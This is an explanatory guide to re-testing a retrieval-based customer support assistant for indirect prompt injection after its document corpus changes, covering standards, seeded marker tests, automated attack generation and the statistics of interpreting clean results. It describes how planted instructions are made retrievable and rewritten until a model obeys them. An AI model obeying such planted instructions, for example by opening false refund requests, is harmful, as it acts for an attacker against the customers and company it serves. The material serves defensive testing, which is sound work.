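PCI DSS has the most specific rule. It requires a penetration test, in which a tester attacks the system as an intruder would, after a "significant change". The tester must be independent of the people who run the system, and must repeat the test to verify any fixes. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* lists what a company must at least consider: new or replaced hardware and software, changes to the flow or storage of card data, changes to the boundary of the card-data systems or their supporting infrastructure, and changes of outside suppliers. The content of documents isn't on the list. If the support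 assistant could reach card data, a new embedding model or refund tool might well count as significant, while a day's tickets almost certainly wouldn't. The Council adds that what counts as significant depends heavily on the environment, so a company can include corpus changes in its own definition.

The standard's schedule for testing network barriers is a better parallel. Companies that wall off their card data from the rest of the network must test the barriers every 12 months, but service providers must test them every six. One of the PCI Security Standards Council's reasons is that service providers' networks tend to be larger and to change more often, which makes the barriers more likely to fail. The same reasoning supports testing a corpus that grows by the minute more often than one that changes monthly. NIST's SP 800-137 (2011) likewise advises agencies to assess frequently changing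 controls more often.

The EU AI Act is legally binding, but its requirements on security and reassessment apply only to high-risk systems. An assistant that answers support questions would not normally be high-risk, but a similar system that screened job applicants would be. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions data poisoning in connection with training data, which doesn't include a retrieval corpus, but the general duty is broad enough to cover planted documents. The Act also requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the rules) after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that affects compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment. Providers can easily foresee routine document updates, so they would probably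 plan for them in the original assessment, and the updates would then not require a new one.

The voluntary guides are more useful for deciding what to test. NIST's profile suggests testing for prompt injection and data poisoning, regularly verifying that security measures still work, and re-assessing a model's risks after adding RAG to it. It doesn't suggest repeating that assessment each time the documents change. More specific advice may come from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, a project that adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to AI. It includes a planned set for assistants built on language models, but the only outline released so far is for predictive AI.

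OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends testing for prompt injection on every external surface, including retrieved documents, and testing the retrieval path separately. It also recommends confirming that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it, because otherwise a tester can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has a separate test for indirect prompt injection.

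A company that chooses its own re-test interval needs a way to defend the choice, and could borrow the procedure in PCI DSS. Where the standard requires an activity only "periodically", the company sets the frequency, supports it with a written risk analysis, and must be able to show that it is adequate. If the company misses a scheduled test, it has to find out why, run the test as soon as possible and document both.

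## Building the re-test

A re-test needs a content scan to check whether the corpus now contains hostile text, and a seeded-attack test to check whether the assistant would obey such text. Passing one test does not show that the system would pass the other. If the corpus is clean, the assistant may still obey the first instruction a customer plants in it. A real payload can also sit in the corpus of an assistant that resists every test instruction, and it could start working after the next change of model.

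### Scanning for hostile text

A scan should read the chunks as the index stores them, because the parser and splitter determine what text reaches the model. Software can search for known attack phrases and invisible characters, then pass each chunk to a detector, and staff can read the flagged chunks. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) proposes a detector that runs locally and specialises in injections that arrive through retrieved text.

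A ready-made detector may not suit the company's documents. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven attacks that add text to a product's description to make a shopping assistant recommend it. No off-the-shelf defence worked against all seven. A small detector fine-tuned on a few attack examples reached an F1 score of 97.3%. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct.

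The company can check its scanner by planting known attacks in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the scanner flags. If the scanner flags only 12 of 20, its report of "no hostile text found" is weak evidence that the corpus is clean, no matter how many chunks the scanner read.

### Planting markers in a copy

The seeded-attack test begins with a copy of the updated index and the surrounding software, with the same settings as the live assistant. The refund tool in the copy only records requests, and the account lookup returns invented customers. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends adding fictitious names and record numbers to the test corpus so that software can flag any answer that reveals one.

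Testers then plant marker instructions, which ask for something harmless that the assistant would never do unprompted, such as adding a made-up code to its answer or opening a refund request for a test order. Each planted document has its own code, so testers can tell from the logs which document's instruction the model followed. Tickets, manual pages and partner pages all need markers, which should enter by the normal route (the ticket form, the release process, the crawler) so that they get the same parsing and source labels as real documents.

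The text around a marker affects whether the retriever returns it. The documentation of *raginject*, an open-source tool that plants test instructions in a RAG system's document store, describes a trial on a corpus of 3,914 pages. The tool copied the best real page for each question and inserted an instruction into the copy. The copy reached the top four results only about half the time, but it reached them in 12 out of 12 attempts when the tool also added the question's text. The company should test both versions and report them separately, since the second represents an attacker who has guessed the question.

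The original page also stays in the store, so the model may see the clean and altered versions together. According to the documentation, this makes the model less likely to follow the injected instructions, so a good result is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks.

Before asking any questions, testers should search for each marker's exact text to confirm that the assistant's retriever can find it. Otherwise, they could mistake a failure to retrieve the planted document for perfect resistance to the injection. This can happen in LlamaIndex, a framework for building RAG systems, because a query engine created before the document was planted keeps an old list of the index's contents and never retrieves the new document.

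### Choosing the questions

Most test questions should come from the assistant's logs, with customers' personal details removed. Logs contain few questions about subjects the company has just added, so testers have to write those questions themselves. For a new manual chapter, they can ask its writers which questions each page is meant to answer.

Test questions should be about the ordinary content of the planted document. If a question is about the planted line itself, an assistant that accurately reports the line will repeat the marker's code, and the test may count that as obedience.

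### Recording where each attack stopped

For every trial, the company should record whether the marker reached the prompt, whether the model obeyed it, and whether the software carried out the action. The test software in *PIDP-Attack* (2026) similarly distinguishes planted text that the retriever missed from planted text that the model read but didn't follow.

A second run should place the marker directly in the prompt. Testers replace one of the five retrieved chunks with the planted chunk, and leave the other four, the source labels and the question unchanged. Pasting in a bare payload is a poorer substitute, because it leaves out the document text that surrounds the instruction in a real attack. Here are invented results from both runs:

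| Run | Trials | Marker in the prompt | Model obeyed | Refund request opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 200 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Marker placed in the prompt | 200 | 200 | 70 | 52 |

In the full run, the model never read 192 of the 200 markers, so the 197 that had no effect do not imply a resistance rate of 98.5%. *raginject* leaves unretrieved markers out of its score for this reason. In the direct run, the model obeyed 35% of the markers it read. The software blocked 18 of the 70 actions the model attempted, which is evidence about the permissions.

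The direct run can't replace the full one, because it assumes that the attack text will be retrieved. Yin and colleagues ran their seven attacks both ways, using 200 shopping questions with each of two retrievers. The simplest attack added a fixed instruction to the product description. When the researchers placed the altered descriptions directly among the candidates, this attack raised them further up the final ranking than any other. When they re-indexed the corpus and ran the whole pipeline, only 59% of those descriptions reached the top ten, because the added text had weakened the match with the question. The average for all seven attacks was 80%. These descriptions had ranked last of ten candidates before the attack, so a small drop was enough to exclude them. Of those that had ranked sixth, 88.5% stayed in the top ten.

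The company also needs a control run with no markers. If the assistant still opens refund requests for some of the questions, those requests aren't evidence that it obeyed injected instructions.

### Judging success and checking the judge

Software can judge an attempted action by checking the refund tool's record for the test order number. Answers are harder to judge. The simplest method is to search each answer for the marker's code, but an assistant may mention the code while explaining that it refuses to follow the instruction. In *raginject*'s own trials with five models, this error lowered one model's score by 8 percentage points and left two others unchanged, so an assistant that explains its refusals can look less secure than one that refuses without explaining.

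The company can have a language model read the answers that the search flagged and decide whether the assistant obeyed the injected instruction or merely quoted it. The *raginject* documentation puts the cost at about a third of that of judging every answer. The model's review removes false alarms, but it can't find successful attacks that the search missed, such as those where the assistant slightly altered the code. Testers should also read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

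Small errors by the judge matter when attacks rarely succeed. Let $p$ be the true attack success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose $p$ is 1%, $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 2%. The measured rate is then 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false. People should read every reported success before anyone acts on the total, which is feasible because there will be few.

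Agreement between language models is a useful but insufficient check on verdicts. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models to review 282 verdicts by a seventh, and the reviewers agreed with its pass-or-fail decision 98.9% of the time. But only seven of those cases concerned indirect prompt injection, and models may share the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a human-labelled sample.

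### Measuring ordinary quality

An assistant that refuses to discuss refunds would do well in a test of planted refund instructions, so the company also has to check answers to ordinary questions in the same session. Zhou recommends a "golden set", which pairs typical questions with facts that a correct answer must contain. For a question about refunds, software could check that the answer gives the refund period as 30 days and doesn't contradict that elsewhere.

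Testers should run the golden set on the copy before planting anything, because planted documents can push good ones out of the top five. During the attack trials, they should also note whether the customer's question still received a correct answer, because defences can impair ordinary performance. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found that three published defences lowered an AI agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

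### Keeping markers out of the live corpus

Some tools delete each planted document after its trial, but according to *raginject*'s documentation, a crash can leave documents behind. It is safest to test on a separate copy of the index that the live assistant can't read, using credentials that can't write to the live index. Testers exclude the copy from backups and delete it after the test.

Markers can also reach the live corpus in less obvious ways. The live pipeline may index a support ticket the day after a test conversation creates it, or the live crawler may find a marker on a test web page. All the codes should therefore begin with the same rare string so that a daily search of the live corpus can detect them. The test system also needs its own cache and conversation memory so that test answers never reach customers.

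### From a successful attack to a regression test

Once a new attack succeeds and the company fixes the weakness, the attack should join the regression set. Zhou describes a two-stage process in which people or automated attackers first explore the system for failures, and testers then turn a selection of the successful attacks into reproducible cases. Under the framework, testers rerun this frozen set whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking changes, and after major corpus updates. Software then checks whether each answer still meets fixed conditions, not whether its wording matches the earlier answer.

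Zhou developed the framework using the example of an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. It remains a proposal. Nobody has evaluated it across several organisations, and it sets no thresholds for passing. Its main advantage is that each failure produces a test that can detect the same failure if it recurs.

A stored case should include the original document as well as the chunk made from it, so that the company can repeat the parsing and splitting. It should also include the source, the question, the forbidden result, and the settings and corpus version under which the attack worked. Testers should replace the attacker's goal with a harmless one of the same kind. For example, a false refund request should become a refund request to the recording tool rather than a request to print a code word, because a model may follow one but not the other.

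After an update, each stored attack can succeed, fail or never reach the model. An attack that never reaches the model shouldn't count as a passed test. The company should run it again with the marker placed in the prompt, and try to adapt the document so that the retriever returns it. *raginject* can compare a run with a saved earlier one and list the attacks that newly succeed, but only if both runs used the same attacks, so testers who add attacks have to record a new baseline.

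### Why a fixed set goes stale

Developers fix the attacks they know about, so a regression set gradually fills with attacks that no longer work and shows less about what a new attacker could do.

Damianakis and Psounis tested three defences by replaying attacks that had worked on the undefended agent. They replayed one attack per scenario, unchanged, against each defence. In the 351 scenarios that all three defences supported, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked. They call these rates a lower bound, because nobody had adapted the attacks to the defences.

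An attack can also fail in a new setting for reasons unrelated to security. The two researchers tried an instruction that came with one collection of test scenarios, unchanged, on 41 scenarios from another, and it worked in none of them. After repeated rewriting, versions of it worked in 12.

The company should therefore keep part of the attack set unchanged, so that it can compare results over time, and add new attacks at each full test. It can also withhold some attacks from the people who write the fixes, to check whether a fix works on attacks they haven't seen.

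### Generating attacks by technique

Damianakis and Psounis's system, AutoPI, looks for many ways to make an agent obey injected instructions. It uses a catalogue of 132 varieties of injection, grouped into 34 techniques, such as disguising the text's source or switching language. One language model writes a short instruction for each variety, fitted to the user's task and the attacker's goal. If an instruction fails, a judge model explains why, and the first model tries up to three other versions of the same variety.

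The main experiment used 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The researchers counted a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeded:

| Method | Most attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's own fixed instruction | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the fixed instruction | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

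Rewriting a good attack broke more scenarios than working through the catalogue, but found fewer kinds of weakness. A rival attacker that had learned through training broke 87.4% of the scenarios within 100 attempts, but with only 21 techniques. Variety arguably matters more for a regression set, since fifty versions of one trick mostly repeat the same test. The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI, because the same catalogue guides its search and defines the score. With equal numbers of successful attacks, its lead over the best rival shrank to about 23 techniques against 20.

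The results were much closer on a more resistant model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The fixed instruction succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, AutoPI in 6, and no other attack in more than 5. Hundreds of extra attempts may therefore reveal few additional vulnerabilities in a resistant model, though 97 scenarios are too few to confirm this.

AutoPI tests agents with hostile text placed where the scenario specifies, so it can't show whether a retriever would select that text. The support company could use the technique to vary the wording of its markers, then plant them in tickets and run the full pipeline. The whole search would take too many calls to repeat after every update, since the run with 529 attempts per scenario called the target about 305,000 times.

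### Letting earlier results guide the next test

CART, from Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research, decides what to test next on the basis of what has already failed. A model called the Challenger writes a test, the target responds, and a Judge scores the result. The system first tries each of 12 risk categories once. After that it often favours weak categories through Thompson sampling, a method for dividing effort between known weaknesses and areas with little data. For a category $r$ with $n_r$ tests and $f_r$ failures so far, it draws a random number

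$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

and tests the category with the highest draw. The number lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a guess at the category's failure rate. Categories with many failures tend to draw high numbers. The guesses for a little-tested category vary widely, so it sometimes wins too. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 found nothing, and 58 of the other 87 went to the two weakest categories.

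A study of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, compared CART with replaying stored prompts unchanged. CART found more failures in every model for which a comparison was available. The gap was largest for agents with tools, where replay found almost none. The tools were mocks, and a planted marker showed whether an agent had obeyed an injection. But many of the failures were unrelated to injection. In the agent tests, most involved registering malicious tools, and other tests covered problems such as unsupported claims.

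The choice of Challenger made a large difference. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, the average failure rate was 58% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. CART is designed to concentrate its tests where failures seem likely, so these rates don't show how often Kimi fails in ordinary use, and a company shouldn't compare CART's failure rate from month to month as a measure of security. It can use such a search to find attacks, add them to the regression set, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and measure change with the frozen part of the set.

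For the support assistant, the categories could be combinations of source and subject, such as tickets about refunds or partner pages about billing. A search that kept finding failures in one combination would run more tests on it.

### What open tools can test

Several open tools cover parts of this procedure. The table follows an October 2026 comparison in *raginject*'s documentation. The maker of one of the tools wrote that comparison, and it counts only documented features. Users could add some of the missing features themselves.

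| Tool | Main purpose | Injection through documents | Planting in the company's own store | Check on retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *raginject* | Regression tests for RAG | 52 built-in attacks | Plants, asks, then deletes | Yes |
| promptfoo | General testing of AI applications | Yes | Generates documents for the user to load | Not built in |
| garak | Scanning models for weaknesses | Yes, sent as a single prompt | Not built in | Not built in |
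| PyRIT | Automating attacks on AI systems | Yes | Not built in | Not built in |
| Giskard, version 3 | Testing applications and answer quality | Part of a wider scan | Not built in | Not built in |

A tool that sends the hostile text straight to the model works for the direct run, but it doesn't test the retriever. *raginject* tests both the model directly and the retriever, but its attacks are fixed to keep runs comparable, so it won't find new ones. According to raginject's documentation, promptfoo and PyRIT can generate attacks.

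*raginject*'s developers tested the 52 attacks on five models by placing the text directly in the prompt. The models blocked between 21% and 90% of the attacks. Adding a defensive system prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's block rate from 31% to 85%. In the documentation, the developers warn against reading these figures as a safety ranking, since the results come from one set of attacks and one untuned prompt.

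*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) describes OpenRAG-Soc, which tests the path from the intake of web content to the final answer. OpenRAG-Soc includes its own collection of social media-style content, interchangeable retrievers, and defences such as cleaning the HTML. It reports how planted text changes the rankings, whether attacks succeed, how answer quality changes and how much delay the defences add. It is useful for comparing parsers or retrievers before choosing one. Its results won't show what would happen with the company's own 40,000 chunks, so the company would still have to plant markers in a copy of its corpus.

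## How many trials to run and what a pass shows

Even if every attack in a seeded-attack test fails, the true attack success rate may still be above zero. An assistant that obeys one planted instruction in 50 will obey none of the instructions in a test of 20 about two times in three. How high the true rate could still be after a clean result depends on the number of trials and on whether they are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another.

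### The limit after no successes

Let $p$ be the true attack success rate and $n$ the number of independent trials. Each attack fails with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If every attack fails, the upper limit on the true attack success rate is the highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. The limit is about 5% for 59 trials and 1% for 299. A tester who always sets limits this way will be right at least 95% of the time, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate in a particular test is below the limit.

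The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly $3/n$, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on clinical trials, recommends the full formula because it works at other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in that formula gives 99% confidence.

When Thornton tested hybrid search, none of the 50 original attacks got both planted documents into the top five. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 5.8% (6% using the 3/n shortcut), so the result is compatible with a true rate of 1 in 20. Thornton reports intervals for the main vector-search results but not for this one.

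The most common formula for error bars, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is useless when the measured rate $\hat p$ is zero, because the error bar is then zero too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the formula also does poorly on small tests in general. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible when the measured rate is near zero.

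*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, uses the Wilson interval. The best defence tested allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper reports an upper limit of 1.58% on the rate of unsafe actions. The formula above gives 1.24%, mainly because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between two. Either method is acceptable, but the company should use the same one every time.

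### Checking that the test can detect a weakness

Zero successful attacks may also mean that the attacks would have failed without the defense. *SearchInject* (2026) tested a filter that removes planted text from search results. The filter reduced the number of planted instructions reaching the top five results from 104 out of 104 to 21. But the researchers could not confirm that either of the two models had followed a planted instruction, even without the filter, and 48 of the 1,248 judgments remained unresolved. They therefore could not determine whether the filter had reduced attack success.

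The company can check the markers themselves by running them on a version of the assistant that it knows to be vulnerable, for example one with a safeguard switched off. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. If the markers also fail on the vulnerable version, then their failing on the live version is no evidence that it is safe.

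The limit also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge detects only 80% of successful attacks and never raises a false alarm, the company should divide the limit by 0.8, which raises it from 1% to 1.25%.

### Trials that share a document or a question

One way to get 300 trials is to plant 30 documents and ask ten questions about each. If one planted instruction is worded in a way the model ignores, the attack will probably fail in all ten trials with that document, and the tenth failure will add little to what the first one showed.

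Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if trials that share a document are no more alike than other trials, and 1 if they always have the same result. With $m$ trials per document, the design effect is

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

and $n$ trials carry roughly the information of $n/\text{DEFF}$ independent ones. For $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$ the design effect is 5.5, so 300 trials are worth about 55.

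The effect can be just as large in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed results on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an average) about three times as large, equivalent to losing roughly nine-tenths of the questions.

Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into the exact limit formula, because the design effect is only an approximation for variances. A beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from document to document, is better. For the 300 clean trials, the choice makes a large difference:

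| Treatment of the 300 trials | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 300 independent trials | 1.0% of trials |
| Beta-binomial model with $\rho = 0.5$ | 3.4% of trials |
| Rough conversion to 55 independent trials | 5.3% of trials |
| 30 documents, each tried with ten questions | 9.5% of documents |

The last row concerns how many documents of this kind would succeed at least once in ten questions, which is a slightly different quantity. It doesn't need a value for $\rho$, which can't be estimated from a run with no successes. Resampling the results doesn't help either. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, points out that resampling identical clusters produces an interval of zero width, which is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

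The company can learn more from 300 trials by planting more documents, asking fewer questions about each, and varying the questions, because trials that share a document or a question are related. Repeating the same trial helps less. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, to get steadier results, because that changes the model's behaviour.

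If a tester revises an attack after each failure, both Kaur and *Cortex* count the series of attempts as one trial. A hundred rewrites of one refund instruction are therefore one trial, and a second trial means starting again with nothing carried over from the first.

The same issue affects published results with no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported none in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, which puts the upper limit at 2.3% of scenarios. Treating the ten attempts at each scenario as 1,290 independent trials would give 0.23%, which is too optimistic.

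### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A run of 299 trials with no successful injections can't rule out a success rate just under 1%, so someone who files 100 hostile tickets may still have a better than even chance of at least one success.

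The 63% chance of success over 100 attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. If 1% of attacks always worked and the other 99% never did, the average rate would still be 1%, but an attacker who repeated one attack 100 times would have only a 1% chance of success. Real systems fall somewhere in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that older model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independence would predict 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the reported rate, but 99% for 100 attempts, which is much too high.

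It is better to measure the effect of repetition than to calculate it from an average. For a case with $N$ recorded attempts, of which $c$ succeeded, *Cortex* estimates the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts as

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the record include no success. If 2 of 20 attempts succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 45%. The company should calculate this for each case and then average the results, since pooling the cases first would hide the differences between them.

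### Comparing the assistant before and after an update

To see whether an update made the assistant more vulnerable, the company should run the same attacks, with the same questions, on both versions. Here are invented results for 300 cases:

| | Succeeded after the update | Failed after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before the update | 20 | 2 |
| Failed before the update | 11 | 267 |

The attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 10.3%. If these rates came from two separate sets of 300 attacks, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 20% of the time. But the same 300 attacks were run both times, and 287 gave the same result, so they provide no evidence of a change in either direction. McNemar's test uses only the other 13, of which 11 went from failing to succeeding and 2 did the reverse. If the update made no difference, each of these was equally likely to change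 either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 2.2%. This is fairly good evidence of a real increase.

For larger counts, let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of cases that changed in each direction. A common version of the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *NetInjectBench* compared its best defence with a safety prompt alone. In 61 scenarios only the assistant with the safety prompt took an unsafe action, and in none did only the better-defended one. This gives a value of 59.

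Some test cases will change result even when nothing else does, because the model's output is partly random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The company can measure this variation by running the old version twice and counting the changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model to see whether its method falsely reports a difference.

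A significance test shouldn't be used to decide whether one old vulnerability has come back. If five attacks start working and none stop, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 6.2%, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but the company should still investigate all five.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Detecting a difference between two low rates takes far more trials than setting a limit on one. With $n$ separate, independent trials for each version and true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula is

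$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The other constant, $z_\beta$, is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. To tell 1% from 3%,

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0099 + 0.0291)}{0.02^2} \approx 765$$

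for each version. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes 4,670 for each, according to Kaur.

Paired testing, which runs each attack on both versions, requires fewer attacks. Suppose the update makes 2.2% of attacks start working and 0.2% stop, so the success rate rises by two points. The paired version of the formula then gives about 460 attacks, though this figure is rough because only about 11 results would change. A company that runs only 100 attacks per update is therefore unlikely to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, and a finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence that the rate stayed the same.

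### False alarms in daily tests

At the 5% level, a daily test has a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm in 30 days. Testing many subjects at once causes the same problem. If the company compares 12 combinations of source and subject, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%.

The Holm correction limits the chance of at least one false positive across a batch of comparisons to 5%. The company sorts the 12 results from strongest to weakest. The strongest must be significant at 5% divided by 12, the next at 5% divided by 11, and so on until one falls short. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for tool-using agents, specifies this correction with McNemar's test.

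Holm's method needs all the results together, so it doesn't suit daily alarms. A simpler approach is to count successes. Suppose the company runs 20 different attacks a day and the normal success rate is 1%:

| Alarm rule | False alarm within a week, at 1% | Alarm within a week if the rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One or more successes on any day | 76% | 99% |
| Two or more successes on any day | 11% | 59% |
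| Four or more successes over the week | 5% | 61% |

The weekly count detects the rise about as often as the second rule, with half the false alarms, but the alarm may come several days later. These rules detect changes in the overall rate, so a person should still look at each successful attack, particularly one the company thought it had fixed.

### Rules for passing and for repeating a run

The company should write down what counts as a pass before it runs the test. If it wants to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, it can choose any row here:

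| Independent trials | Successes allowed | Chance of failing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of failing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 26% | 78% |
| 473 | 1 | 8% | 68% |
| 628 | 2 | 3% | 61% |

The shortest test often fails an assistant that meets the target. However, a company that runs 299 trials, sees one successful injection and then extends the test to 473 can no longer claim 95% confidence, because it has given itself a second chance to pass.

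The rule's strictness should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. That regulator would need 915 clean trials.

Payloads that do very different amounts of damage need separate limits. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attacks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Their average success rate was 57%, but the individual rates differed widely. However, keeping separate limits low takes many more trials. If the company divides 300 trials equally among 12 kinds of attack and sees no successes, the limit for each kind is 11%.

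Stored attacks from the regression set need a stricter rule, under which any success fails the test. If a failed case could pass on a rerun, an attack that works 10% of the time would have to succeed twice in a row to count, and the test would catch it only 1% of the time. The company should use reruns to estimate how often the attack works, never to overturn the first result. Even after 20 reruns with no successes, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is 14%.

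If a trial fails for a technical reason, such as a server timeout, it has no result and the company can repeat it. *PACE* fixed its retry policy in advance and reports technical failures as a separate rate. If they exceed 5% of a set of runs, it removes that set from the main results. This cap limits how many awkward results a tester can discard as technical failures.

### What more trials can't supply

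These limits apply only to attacks like those tested. Kaur shows that a clean result places no limit on failures elsewhere without an assumption linking the test to real use, since the failures may all occur in cases the test hardly covers. For instance, the 5.8% limit for hybrid search did not apply to attacks optimised for both keywords and embeddings, which reached the top five every time in a smaller corpus.

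CAISI found the same problem in a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but when testers wrote new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Running more trials of the old attack would only have made the 11% estimate more precise. If the 6,000 failed injections that Willison discussed were independent, they would put an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate, but only for the kinds of attacks people tried.

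A limit also doesn't carry over to the next version of the corpus, because an update changes the documents that compete with a planted text for retrieval. A run of 3,000 clean trials on Monday gives a limit of 0.1% for Monday's index. If the writers merge the refund pages on Tuesday, some of the same markers may reach the prompt for the first time, and the company would have to test the new index to find out how the model responds.

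## Setting the interval between tests

Each corpus update makes earlier test results less reliable, so the company has to decide how long to wait before testing again. Hostile text may stay in the corpus for weeks if tests are too far apart, but testing too often makes staff spend their time reviewing false alarms.

Engineers have a similar problem with equipment that fails silently, such as a standby generator that nobody knows is broken until the power goes out. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known approach, which Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. Each inspection costs money, and so does each day that a failure goes unnoticed, so the best schedule has the lowest total cost.

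The same reasoning works for a corpus if we treat the arrival of a hostile document as the failure and a content scan as the inspection. Nobody seems to have published such a model or checked one against real incidents, so the version below is an untested application of inspection theory. The figures in the example are invented.

### How long a hostile document stays live

Let $T$ be the number of days between scans, $d$ the chance that a scan finds a given hostile document, and $r$ the number of days staff take to remove a document after a scan finds it.

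If the document arrives at a random time, the next scan is $T/2$ days away on average, the same result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives for machines. It takes $1/d$ scans on average to find the document, so after the first scan there are $1/d - 1$ more intervals to wait. The mean exposure window is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right) + r = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + r.$$

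If weekly scans catch every hostile document and removal takes one day, each one stays live for 4.5 days on average. If each scan has only a 50% chance of catching a given document, the average rises to 11.5 days.

### The cheapest interval

Now let $\lambda$ be the number of hostile documents that arrive per day, $h$ the expected loss per day while one is live, and $C$ the cost of a scan. The average cost per day is

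$$\frac{C}{T} + \lambda h \left[T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + r\right].$$

The first term falls as scans become rarer and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives

$$\frac{C}{T^2} = \lambda h\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda h\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}}.$$

Kaio and Osaki's approximate solution for inspections that can miss a failure reduces to the same formula when failures occur at a constant rate and inspections take no time.

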